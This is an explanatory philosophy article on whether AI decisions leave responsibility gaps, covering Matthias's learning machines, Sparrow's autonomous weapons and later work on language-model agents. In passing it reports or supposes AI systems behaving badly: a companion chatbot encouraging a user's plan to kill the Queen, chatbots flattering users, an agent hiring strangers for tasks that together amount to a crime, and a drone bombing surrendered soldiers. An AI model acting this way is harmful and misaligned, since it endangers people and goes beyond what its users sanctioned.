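# Responsibility Gaps and Human Accountability for AI Decisions

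## What responsibility requires and what would count as a gap

A responsibility gap exists when someone ought to be responsible for what an automated system did, but no person or group meets the conditions for responsibility to the degree that seems called for. Andreas Matthias introduced the term to the ethics of technology in a 2004 article about machines that keep learning after they leave their makers, and writers on autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and medical software have argued over it since. Philosophers also apply the term to companies and states. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), a survey of the field, opens with a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual whose fault was serious enough to match the disaster.

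Whether AI systems produce such gaps depends a good deal on what we mean by responsibility, and the word has several meanings. An invented case helps to distinguish them.

### A missed cancer

A hospital takes more chest scans than its radiologists can read, so it buys a sorting system from a software developer, which trained it on several years of old scans and on what doctors later found in those patients. The system sends some new scans to a radiologist and files the rest as clear, and no doctor ever looks at the ones it clears. It keeps learning after installation, adjusting how it sorts as biopsy results and later diagnoses come in. Before approving the purchase, the head of radiology read the developer's test results and ran a trial on the hospital's own scans.

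Some months later, the system marks one patient's scan as clear. The scan shows a small tumour that a radiologist would normally have spotted. By the time the patient has symptoms, the cancer has spread, and the patient dies. Nobody can explain why the system marked the scan as clear.

The tumour, the sorting, the training and the purchase are among the things causally responsible for this death, meaning that they helped bring it about. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. Before this patient arrived, the head of radiology already had a duty to see that her department read scans properly. Legal liability is a duty in law to pay or be punished. It does not always require moral fault. Under strict liability, a court could order the hospital to compensate the family without finding that anyone did wrong. Moral responsibility concerns whether somebody may fairly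 be blamed for the death, or owes the family an explanation or an apology.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made similar distinctions in 1968 with a story about a sea captain, which the encyclopedia article *Responsibility* retells. The captain loses his ship and holds the winter storms responsible. A criminal court convicts him of negligence, and a civil court finds him liable for the lost lives and property. He is also morally responsible for the deaths. Hart added capacity responsibility, roughly the ability to understand what one is doing and to control one's conduct accordingly. Storms lack this ability, and most people who write about responsibility gaps think present AI systems lack it too.

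The dispute over gaps is about moral responsibility. Even if an insurer paid the patient's family in full, that would not settle whether anyone was to blame.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions on moral responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains. The control condition requires that the person had suitable control over the act or its outcome. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, the relevant facts and risks. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), also in that encyclopedia, lists three conditions because it separates a causal link to the outcome from the freedom to choose, but the content is much the same.

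John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave one of the most influential accounts of control in 1998. On their view, responsibility requires "guidance control", which means that the conduct comes from the person's own way of deciding and that this way of deciding responds to reasons. A driver who would brake on seeing a child has guidance control of the car. Nobody at the hospital had guidance control over the sorting of this scan, and the radiologist on duty did not know that the scan existed.

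That does not yet clear everyone, because responsibility can come from an earlier choice. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *Truth About Tracing*, discuss Dan, who gets drunk at a party and runs over a pedestrian on the way home. Dan is too drunk to avoid the accident when it happens, but he is still responsible because he had control over whether to get drunk. Responsibility for a later outcome that rests on an earlier free choice is called derived responsibility. It has its own knowledge requirement, which is that Dan must have been in a position at the party to appreciate where the drinking might lead.

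If anyone at the hospital or the developer is to blame for the patient's death, it is presumably in this derived way, through the decision to build the system, buy it, or leave it running unsupervised. But the parallel with Dan is imperfect. Getting drunk before driving is reckless whether or not anyone gets hurt, so Dan's blame for the accident can derive from that earlier act. Approving a carefully tested system because patients are waiting too long for results may be a good decision. On the usual account, derived blame requires an earlier blameworthy act, so a reasonable decision to buy the system cannot be its source.

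Philosophers disagree about the knowledge condition more sharply than its plain wording suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John seems to need some awareness of what he is doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences and, on some views, an alternative. The head of radiology knew that the system she was approving would leave scans unread, and she knew of alternatives, such as hiring more staff or letting the queue grow.

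Some philosophers hold that to be responsible for a harm, a person must have foreseen an event of exactly the kind that occurred. Others require only a general belief that someone might get hurt. The two views give the same result for an ordinary missed tumour, since any buyer of an AI system that reads scans would worry about that. They differ if the system fails in some bizarre way, such as starting to clear every scan from one machine after a routine repair. A buyer who foresaw "some missed cancers" then meets the general requirement but arguably not the specific one.

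Ignorance excuses a person only if they are not to blame for it. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, use car brakes to illustrate the usual distinction between recklessness and negligence. Someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, and someone who has never bothered to have the brakes checked is negligent. By ordinary standards, a head of radiology who missed a warning in the manual because they never opened it is negligent and blameworthy.

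A group of philosophers led by Michael Zimmerman would excuse her more often than that. They argue that blame requires awareness, so she is to blame for her ignorance only if she caused it by an earlier act, such as throwing the manual away, that she knew was wrong at the time. If she didn't know, the same test applies to that earlier ignorance, and in many cases there is no knowing wrong to be found. Most philosophers resist this conclusion, and some reply that a forgotten or unspoken belief counts as awareness. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy even though the allergy never crossed her mind. The dispute matters for AI because, if Zimmerman is right, nobody is to blame for a great deal of everyday carelessness, and machines would only add to the responsibility gaps that already exist.

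### Attributability, answerability and accountability

A person who meets both conditions can be responsible in more than one way. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), David Shoemaker argued that a complete theory of responsibility has to cover three distinct conceptions of it. He developed them in his 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, which Talbert (2016) reviews in detail.

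An act is attributable to a person when it reflects her character or values, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. She is answerable for it when she owes others an explanation or justification. Shoemaker links answerability to the quality of her judgment, in that one can sensibly ask her why she did this instead of refraining. She is accountable when others may fairly blame her, sanction her or make her repair the harm, and the relevant quality is her regard for other people.

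Shoemaker argues that these kinds of responsibility are separate because some people seem to qualify for one and not another. A psychopath's cruelty is attributable to him, and disdain is a fitting response. But Shoemaker thinks that blaming someone angrily means demanding that they take up the victim's point of view, which the psychopath cannot do, so he is not accountable. Conversely, someone who slights a friend on a whim may be accountable even though the whim reveals nothing about her character. Talbert is unconvinced about the psychopath because people also feel blaming anger towards the dead and towards committed torturers, with no hope of getting through to them.

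Suppose the hospital's head of radiology approved the system to save money and hardly cared how many cancers it missed. That indifference is attributable to her. Suppose instead that she weighed the decision carefully. She is still answerable, because she owes the family an account of why her department let scans go unread. She is also accountable only if she fell short somewhere, and she may not have. Much of the disagreement about responsibility gaps concerns cases in which someone must answer for a death but is not to blame for it.

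Angela Smith (2012) rejects the threefold division in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She holds that to be responsible for something is to be open in principle to a demand to justify it, and that what Shoemaker calls accountability is answerability in cases where the person has violated an obligation to someone else. If Smith is right, a careful head of radiology who successfully justifies her decision is fully responsible for it, and she avoids blame because her justification is good. On Shoemaker's view, we still have to ask whether she is a fair target for blame, because finding such a target meets a different need from getting an explanation. Da Silva applies this to gaps, arguing that if the senses are distinct, finding someone to answer does not show that there is someone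 to hold accountable, or the reverse.

### Two definitions of a gap

Johannes Himmelreich offered a definition in 2019 that Da Silva considers a plausible first attempt at necessary and sufficient conditions. A responsibility gap exists if and only if:

1. a merely minimal agent does something;
2. no one is responsible for it;
3. had a human being done it, that person would be responsible for it.

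A merely minimal agent is one that can decide and act in some limited sense but cannot itself bear responsibility. Himmelreich had autonomous weapons in mind, but the definition also covers companies.

Suppose the act is filing the patient's scan as clear. The third condition seems easy to meet, since a radiologist who missed an ordinary, visible tumour and filed that scan as clear would normally have to take responsibility for it. It would fail if the tumour were so faint that a competent doctor would have missed it too. People disagree about the other two conditions. Someone who regards the system as a tool, like a thermometer, will deny that it "does" anything in the sense the first condition requires. If that is right, there is no gap, even if the other conditions are met. The second condition fails if anyone, such as the head of radiology or the developer, is responsible for the filing.

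In 2018, Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer defined a responsibility gap by two conditions. First, it seems fitting to hold one or more people to account for an event to a certain degree. Second, either it is not fitting to hold anyone to account for it, or it is fitting to hold some people individually to account, but only to a lesser degree. The definition does not require a machine to be an agent, and the event can simply be a patient's death.

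The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same facts. Suppose the head of radiology meant to have a doctor re-read a sample of the cleared scans each week but let the practice lapse. This small fault makes her slightly to blame for the death. If slight responsibility counts as responsibility, Himmelreich's second condition fails and there is no gap. By Köhler and his colleagues' definition, there may well be a gap, because the death of a patient whom a single glance would have saved seems to call for more blame than she deserves for letting the checks lapse. Da Silva also favors comparing amounts, pointing out that in the standard examples some individuals are responsible for part of what happened, but their shares add up to too little.

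A definition that compares amounts of responsibility depends heavily on the word "seem". Grieving families and angry journalists can feel that somebody must be held responsible when nobody should be. Da Silva therefore calls a mismatch a gap only if the intuitions behind it are robust and plausibly justified. Both definitions come from writers who doubt that such gaps occur and wanted to state precisely what they were denying.

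### Floods and missing records

Suppose that a flood cuts the hospital's power and a patient on a ventilator dies, although the staff had taken every reasonable precaution. The family may want someone to blame, but there is no responsibility gap. Himmelreich's definition rules the case out because a flood is not an agent, even a minimal one. For Köhler and his colleagues it drops out because, on reflection, it does not seem fitting to hold anyone to account. (If the hospital had kept its generators in a basement beside a river, somebody might well be to blame, and then there is no gap for the opposite reason.)

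To apply Himmelreich's explanation to the missed cancer, one has to ask whether the sorting system is more like a clerk or the weather. With the other explanation, one can ask whether the family's demand for someone to blame is reasonable, without deciding what kind of thing the system is. Someone who thinks every AI accident is like a flood could argue for that view using either explanation, but would need different evidence for each.

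Not knowing who did something is different from a responsibility gap. Suppose an employee switched off a safety check that would have caught the tumour, and the hospital has since lost the logs. The employee meets the control and knowledge conditions, so there is no gap on either definition, even though the hospital can't identify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. So many people and failings contributed that it is hard to identify the person who should answer and make amends (the problem of many hands), but it does not follow that nobody was morally responsible.

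In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) would redraw this line. He considers the existing concept defective and proposes replacing it with two others. One, the "epistemic responsibility gap", is the difficulty of identifying who is to blame, and the other concerns control that lies in the wrong place. This proposal has some practical merit, since a family that cannot find the culprit is not much better off than a family that has none. But the two situations need different remedies. Better logs would solve the case of the switched-off safety check, but they would not help with a death in which everyone's conduct is already known and nobody was at fault.

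### What "fully accountable" could mean

The opposite claim, that people can remain fully accountable for what AI systems decide, needs similar care. It has at least three readings, and an argument for one often does not support the others.

The mildest requirement is that every output has someone who can answer for it. A hospital could meet this requirement by making its head of radiology answer for everything its AI system files. How much that achieves depends on what the answer has to contain. She can explain why the hospital uses the system and what its tests showed, but not why the system cleared a particular scan.

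A stronger reading is that someone is to blame for every wrongful harm. If a harm counts as wrongful only when some person culpably wronged the victim, this claim is true by definition and we learn nothing about AI from it. If a harm is instead wrongful whenever it would have been wrong for a human to cause it in the same way, the claim could be false, and the patient's death is a possible counterexample.

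The most demanding reading requires the blame people bear to match the harm. Blame and harm often fail to match even when no machine is involved. If two drivers are equally careless but only one kills a cyclist, it is hard to see how the blame due to each could both reflect their carelessness and match the damage. Someone who finds a mismatch in the hospital case therefore still has to show that the machine made it worse. Himmelreich's definition bears most directly on whether there is someone to blame at all, while Köhler and his colleagues define a gap as a failure of blame to match harm.

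People who defend such claims often add the words "in principle", which are also ambiguous. They may mean that the facts that make someone responsible exist, even if no investigator could establish them. In this sense, the employee who switched off the safety check is accountable in principle, even though the logs are gone and nobody can hold the employee accountable in practice. An inquiry under pressure can also make the opposite mistake and name a radiologist who never had control of anything. But "in principle" can also mean that the hospital could have made sure someone was responsible, for instance by requiring a doctor to look at every scan before filing it. This weaker claim can be true even if there is a gap in the hospital as it actually stands.

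One way to test for a gap in the stricter sense is to imagine a complete record of the hospital case, covering everything that each person at the developer and the hospital did, knew and could have found out. If a reader could identify people in it whose responsibility was as great as the death warrants, there was no gap, even if the real investigators could prove little.

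## The case that some machine decisions leave no one responsible

Some philosophers think that even a complete record of what everyone did and knew in an AI accident could show no one who was responsible enough for the harm. Later pessimists draw on two articles that make this case, one by Andreas Matthias on learning machines of all kinds and one by Robert Sparrow on autonomous weapons. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

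### How control passes from maker to user

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from Fischer and Ravizza's control condition. With ordinary machines, he thinks, the operating manual determines who has this control. It specifies how the machine will behave, so a user who follows it can make the machine carry out her decisions. By switching the machine on, she accepts responsibility for what it does as long as it behaves as specified. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. The manual can be an unwritten understanding. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

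Sometimes neither party has enough control. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a Mars vehicle from Earth through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss, as it does with other accidents that are no one's fault.

He then gives the vehicle a program that learns. It films the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and avoids ground that looks like the parts it found difficult. It falls into a hole again, but this time the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and correctly coded, and that the vehicle based its decision on experience it gathered only after landing.

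Matthias's second case is an elevator system that adapts to a building's traffic to shorten waiting times. Such systems were already in use in 2004. The elevator leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and missing his meeting costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the best possible performance, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

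The third case is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for use in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A false alarm can cost a healthy patient money and cause great distress. Matthias still thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer, because the programmer chose the less dangerous kind of error and the customers knew the program's limits.

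In the last case, an advanced version of AIBO, the robot dog that Sony had sold since 1999, learns that galloping saves battery power. It gallops around an apartment and injures a small child. Matthias asks whether responsibility lies with the manufacturer, the parents who switched the robot on, or nobody.

In each case the machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned in use. No manual can specify what such a machine will do, so the user cannot get control of it from a manual, and the manufacturer no longer has control either. Matthias concludes that the machine does some things for which neither can justly be held responsible, and he calls this growing class of actions the responsibility gap.

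The four cases do not support him equally well. On Himmelreich's definition, a responsibility gap exists only if a human who did the same thing would be responsible. Two of the cases fail that test. A human driver who judged Martian ground by its resemblance to ground she had already crossed would not be at fault for driving into the hole, nor would a pathologist be at fault for raising a false alarm out of sensible caution. The robot dog is a better example, because an adult who charged around an apartment and knocked a child over would normally be responsible.

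### Errors as a feature

Matthias describes the programmer's loss of control as gradual. A programmer who writes every instruction herself can inspect and correct the program, so any error is hers. An expert system, which draws conclusions from a store of written rules, may apply them in an order she did not foresee, but she can still read the rules. A neural network contains only numerical weights, so she has to run test cases and infer from its responses what it has learned. In genetic programming, she does not write the final program at all, because simulated evolution produces it. Autonomous agents act where she cannot see them, and she may hear of a fault long after it occurs.

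Reinforcement learning matters most to his argument. A reinforcement learning system tries out actions and adjusts to the results, and it keeps doing so while in use. Suppose such a system controls the elevators in a tower that is hosting a week-long conference on the 34th floor. A good system will learn to keep idle elevators waiting there, and will have to learn to stop when the conference ends. It can learn either pattern only by trying actions that may turn out badly. The designer therefore has to permit some errors if the system is to keep learning.

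This is why Matthias doesn't treat the stranded executive like the exploding candle. The candle had a defect, for which the manufacturer is responsible, while the elevator was doing what a learning elevator has to do. But even if some errors are unavoidable, the designer still has a lot of control over which ones occur. Designers can let an elevator experiment with where it waits without letting it experiment with its brakes, and the designers of the cancer program decided in which direction it would err.

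### Checking every output, or giving the machines up

Matthias argues that it is often impossible for a person to check everything the machine does and so take responsibility for it. The cancer program is meant for places without an expert, and nobody would need it if an expert were available to check each diagnosis. Some machines, such as radar-based flight controls, use information that the operator lacks. Others, such as the computer controlling a nuclear power plant, handle too many variables too quickly for anyone to follow.

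He also counts supervision as impossible when the reasons are economic, which is harder to accept. The hospital with the scan-sorting system had radiologists who could have looked at the cleared scans, but too few to check every scan promptly. Somebody decided to leave those scans unread and can be asked to defend that decision.

The other solution is to stop using learning machines. Matthias says that planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complex for simple programs that people can verify, and that most citizens would not accept leaving these tasks undone. His argument is plausible for medicine but much less so for a robot dog, because nobody needs a toy that revises its own way of running. The injured child's parents could fairly ask why Sony sold one.

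Matthias usually treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he claims more than his premises support. Fair blame may require control, but under strict liability the elevator company could have to pay for the missed meeting regardless of what it could predict. Whether anyone is liable for a learning machine's actions therefore depends on the country's law, which legislators can change. Matthias partly acknowledges this in a note on the elevator, where he says that product liability differs between countries and that the moral question remains even where nobody is liable.

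He also allows "responsible" to mean either able to explain oneself or open to reactions such as resentment and praise. A manufacturer that could not control how long a particular passenger waited may not deserve resentment for the delay, but it can still explain why it sold elevators that learn by trial and error while serving passengers. His argument is therefore most convincing when it is about blame.

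### Sparrow's robot war crime

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks whom we should put on trial if a robot commits a war crime. In his example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken its target or misunderstood its orders. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other troops, but they do not justify the act. A human pilot who did the same would immediately face charges.

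Sparrow would hold the programmers responsible only if they had been negligent. If they warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer is a more natural candidate. Officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target, because they accept that risk when they give the order to fire. Sparrow thinks the same reasoning covered the weapons of 2007, but that blaming the officer becomes less fair as weapons become more autonomous. In his view, the reasoning fails when a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it.

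The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow argues that a morally responsible agent must be one we can at least imagine punishing, and that punishment must make the offender suffer. Docking a robot's wages, restraining it or destroying it would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy, and only if we would owe it something when it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow believes that machines will never meet this standard. If they did, they would be moral persons, and sending them into battle would defeat the purpose of building them, which was to spare soldiers' lives.

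Sparrow's next premise is that fighting a war justly requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths. If nobody takes responsibility for the decision to kill enemy soldiers, he says, we treat them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues on practical grounds that the rules of war govern people's conduct, so the rules can't be applied, or violations prosecuted, unless the people responsible can be identified. Sparrow accepts that nobody can justly be held responsible for some accidents, but he considers a weapon unacceptable if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties it causes.

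An army could respond by making the commanding officer responsible for whatever the weapon does. Sparrow objects that this would risk punishing officers for things they could not control. He concludes that deploying the weapon would be unethical because it would be unfair either to the people it may kill or to the officer who will take the blame.

He agrees that requiring human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he does not expect armies to keep requiring it. Air combat may become too fast for human decisions, an enemy can jam the radio link, and once one country stops requiring approval, others will have a strong incentive to follow. Approval may also mean little if a pilot relies on a computer to tell friend from foe.

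In later work, Sparrow relied more directly on the idea that these weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants. A reply, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the weapons are no different in this way from those armies already accept. This is a serious problem for the moral half of his premise, but it does not affect the practical half.

### Child soldiers

Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to argue that something can be independent enough to relieve its commander of responsibility without being responsible itself. Child soldiers make decisions that their commanders do not control, but they do not fully understand the moral significance of what they do, so they are not fit to be punished. He adds that unreliability is not the source of the difficulty, because a child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. He expects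 autonomous weapons to fall between tools and moral agents in the same way.

The comparison helps Sparrow less than he suggests. Few people would excuse a commander who sent armed children into a village where they killed civilians. The likely explanation is derived responsibility, since arming children is already a serious wrong and the commander could see where it might lead. Sparrow could reply that sending a well-tested weapon into battle is different because it is not wrong in itself. But he himself concludes that deploying autonomous weapons is unethical. An officer who knew this and deployed one anyway would resemble Dan, who got drunk before driving, and would be to blame for the deaths.

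Sparrow has a possible answer in a note. He concedes that other people can share responsibility for what an autonomous agent does, for instance by creating the circumstances in which it acts, but he insists that the agent is still the author of its own action. On that view, the officer is to blame for using a forbidden weapon, but nobody is fully to blame for the decision to bomb these prisoners. This claim is narrower than the claim that no one is responsible, and it fits Köhler and his colleagues' definition better than Himmelreich's.

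### Who defends the view now

*Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) names only four writers as pessimists who think the gap is real and resists solution: Matthias, Sparrow, Roff and de Jong. Others accept part of the argument but try to bridge the gap. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) agrees with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in war, but suggests that a person of high standing could accept that responsibility in advance.

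Matthias has become gloomier. In the 2023 Irish Times article *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, he said the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss". He also said AI was not the main problem, because large companies and rich people already escape responsibility for much of what they do.

Marc Champagne defends the gap more directly in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025). He replies to Peter Königs, who accepted that gaps may arise but saw little reason to worry about them. He also answers Huzeyfe Demirtas, who compares a military AI that kills the wrong person to an arrow that hits a bystander although the soldier took every precaution. Champagne objects that the arrow just goes astray, whereas an autonomous machine can work properly and still do something that nobody chose. He compares the machine instead to the cartoon revolver in *Who Framed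 Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys that decide for themselves where to fly.

Champagne says that only autonomy in a strict sense, resembling free will, creates a responsibility gap, and that a robot is not truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input into the particular deed. He also says that nobody has yet built robots that make their own decisions. Yet he relies on Matthias's elevator to show that learning breaks the link between a machine and its makers. The elevator company chose the system's goal and learning method, which looks like input into everything the elevator does. By Champagne's standard, then, the elevator does not create a gap, and it is doubtful that any existing AI system does.

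### Language models and agents

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) identify two features of the machines that worried Matthias: they act with little human supervision, and they adapt to their surroundings. AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks through other software, clearly have the first feature. But they often adapt less than Matthias's elevator, because a language model's weights typically stay fixed between releases. The developer can therefore test the same model that people will use, although no set of tests can cover everything they might ask of it.

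*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that chatbots used as advisers by lonely people produce a responsibility gap with several layers. The model predicts likely text, invents facts and flatters its users, while the engineers, designers and companies involved can each blame the system's complexity. Their ability to deflect blame in this way is a real concern. But developers know that language models invent facts and flatter people, so these are poor examples of behaviour that nobody could foresee.

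AI agents provide better examples. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that we usually hold a machine's operator responsible, but an autonomous agent may not have a human operator. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers agents that hire people through freelance platforms. Suppose a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent pursues it by paying strangers to do small jobs that together amount to a crime. The strangers may not know what they are taking part in. The user did not ask for a crime, the developer could not predict one, and the law does not treat the agent as capable of having a guilty mind.

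Krook also discusses the real case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion in December 2021 that he intended to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise". Police arrested Chail carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Under English law a few approving words can make someone an accessory, so a human friend who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty too. Chail was responsible for what he did, but it is less clear who, if anyone, was responsible for encouraging him. Krook notes that the judge did not focus on the company behind the chatbot.

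Krook proposes new laws, including strict liability for users and hired workers where the risks are common knowledge, and for developers where the harm is to the public. If these would work, a legislature can close the gap he describes in criminal law, though whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question.

Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, sees a related loss of control in avatars that use a language model to speak or act for a real person. A lecturer can address a new audience through an avatar that translates her speech as she talks, but only by giving up control over the exact words. Constantinescu thinks the lecturer can still be responsible for what the avatar says under four conditions, which concern her understanding, the model's personalization, her right to veto and her control over the outcome.

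In medicine, the evidence suggests that older problems are getting worse. *Accountability for large language models in health care* (2026) argues that language models intensify existing gaps rather than create an entirely new kind. It describes a patient who is harmed after following a chatbot's advice about how urgently to seek care. The clinician did not write the advice, the health authority had approved the tool for a less risky use, and the vendor disclaims liability. This may not be a gap in the strict sense, since somebody put the tool to a use that nobody had approved. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a review of 21 publications, warns that when several agents work together, even developers may be unable to follow the intermediate steps. As with the Boeing crashes, the difficulty there is finding out who was at fault.

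For language models, Sparrow's claim that the machine cannot be responsible can also be supported without his theory of punishment. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that a responsible agent must be able to make commitments and own its actions, and that a language model does neither. Its outputs vary because the software picks words partly at random, which is not choosing. If Keshet is right, however, Sparrow's case against blaming the officer is weaker, because he excuses the officer on the grounds that the weapon makes its own choice, and a weapon run by a language model would not.

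### Which premises carry the weight

Matthias and Sparrow both argue by elimination, ruling out, one at a time, the people who might be responsible. Even if every step is sound, several people's partial responsibility might still add up to enough.

Matthias's argument depends most on the premise that a responsible person needs control over the particular thing the machine did. Manufacturers have a good deal of control over other things, such as whether to sell the machine and what it is free to try. Matthias grants that an elevator company might be responsible for selling its product without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point. He also dismisses statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97 percent of elevators operate within 1 percent of their best performance, because it does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. This will not satisfy someone who thinks a general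 expectation of harm is enough for blame. Unpredictability also does not automatically produce a gap. Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, agree with Matthias that responsibility depends on foreseeability but deny that neural networks create a special gap, because they think human actions are just as hard to foresee.

Matthias also needs a reason to think that somebody *ought* to be responsible. He is content for society to absorb the loss of the Mars vehicle in the sandstorm, and it is not obvious why the loss of the learning vehicle should be different. His main answer is that society depends more and more on such machines, and that leaving their harms without a responsible person threatens both our moral framework and the basis of legal liability. This is a reason to worry about the harms taken together, but it doesn't show that any one of them calls for someone to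 blame.

Sparrow supplies the missing premise for war, where killing is deliberate and governed by rules. That premise is harder to apply to hospitals or elevators, where people already accept that some deaths are nobody's fault. His argument also requires the weapon to have enough autonomy to excuse the officer but not enough to be responsible itself. He admits that the sense in which such a machine could choose differently "must remain somewhat mysterious". Critics who regard machines as tools deny that they have this kind of autonomy.

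Neither argument covers every harm that AI causes. Under both, people are still responsible for ordinary negligence, and Sparrow's does not apply to weapons that merely sometimes miss. In the hospital case, the sorting system kept learning after installation. If it cleared the fatal scan because of something it learned from later biopsy results, the death fits Matthias's argument closely. If the fault was there on delivery and a reasonable test would have revealed it, the developer or the head of radiology may be to blame for negligence. Since nobody can explain why the system cleared the scan, the hospital may never find out which of these happened.

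## The case that people stay responsible because machines are their tools

Matthias and Sparrow think a machine's independence weakens the responsibility of the people behind it. But many people's first reaction is that a machine is a tool, so its makers or users must be responsible for what it does. Porter (2021) calls this the Standard View in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*. *Mind the gap*, an article on robots and responsibility, connects this view with an "instrumental theory of technology" that shapes how people usually assign responsibility for machines.

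Several of the philosophers who defend this view in detail grant that AI systems act and decide in a limited sense, but argue that people remain responsible anyway.

### Dogs and machines

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that some AI systems are agents. He adopts a theory of mind on which a system is an agent if it represents its surroundings, has a goal, and acts when the surroundings don't match the goal. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, probably qualifies, because it represents the board, aims to win, and chooses its moves accordingly. But Köhler, like most writers on the subject, assumes that such systems are only minimal agents, as animals and children are.

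People already use minimal agents as instruments. They ride horses, keep cats to control pests and train dogs to find drugs. If a police dog bites a bystander, we ask whether the people involved took proper care. The trainer should have prepared the dog for its job, made sure the handler could control it and warned of the risks. The handler should have known those risks and kept the dog away from innocent people. Anyone who failed in these duties is responsible for the bite. Köhler sees no relevant difference between a dog and an AI system that works under human supervision, so he applies the same reasoning to both. He thinks the duties should be stricter for AI because designers and users have more control over an AI system than trainers and handlers have over a dog.

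To show that agency makes no moral difference, he compares a dog with a machine that behaves partly at random. If each has a five percent chance of harming a bystander, using one seems no better or worse than using the other.

The obvious objection is that nobody can predict what a learning system will do, which Köhler says can mean two things. Sometimes people have no idea whether or how a system will carry out its task. That is harmless with a chess program, but anyone who deploys an armed robot that way is reckless. In other cases the system is reliable and well tested, but people can't rule out a harmful result. The same is true of any risky instrument, and users who know about the risk will often be responsible if something goes wrong. If the risk was low and everyone took due care, the harm is an accident and no one is responsible.

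The comparison with dogs is a good answer to the view that an instrument's agency by itself frees people from responsibility for what it does. It is less useful for deciding particular cases, because people have long experience of what dogs do and how to restrain them, whereas Köhler admits that we still have to work out what the duties for AI are.

### Supervising a machine

Köhler was replying to Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017). Nyholm believes that people worry about responsibility gaps because they imagine machines acting on their own. A self-driving car pursues a goal, responds to its surroundings and follows traffic rules, but people set that goal and can stop the car or change its software.

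Nyholm compares a child playing with toys while its parents watch to a child raking leaves because a parent asked it to, with the parent checking the work. The first child is acting alone, while the second is acting together with the parent, even if the child does nearly all the raking. Nyholm thinks the car is like the second child, so he asks which partner is responsible. He imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative. The adult is responsible, even though the child carries the gun and does most of the work.

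Two crashes in 2016 show how the human partner can vary. In February, one of Google's test cars hit a bus, and Google said it bore some responsibility. In May, a Tesla in autopilot mode collided with a truck, killing the man in the Tesla. Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks it makes sense to hold drivers responsible if they supervise the car, and engineers if they monitor and update it. He suggests asking who supervises the car, who can take over or stop it, whose preferences its driving follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works.

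Köhler agrees about who is responsible in these cases but denies that the car and the human act together. Acting together requires a shared intention. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, which Köhler considers Nyholm's best hope, both partners must intend that *they* do the thing, intend to do it through plans that fit together, and know this about each other. A passenger who uses a car to get home needs no such intention, and neither does the car. Köhler would say that the adult in the bank robbery uses the child as an instrument. His objection seems right, but defenders of human responsibility can accept it with very little change to their position.

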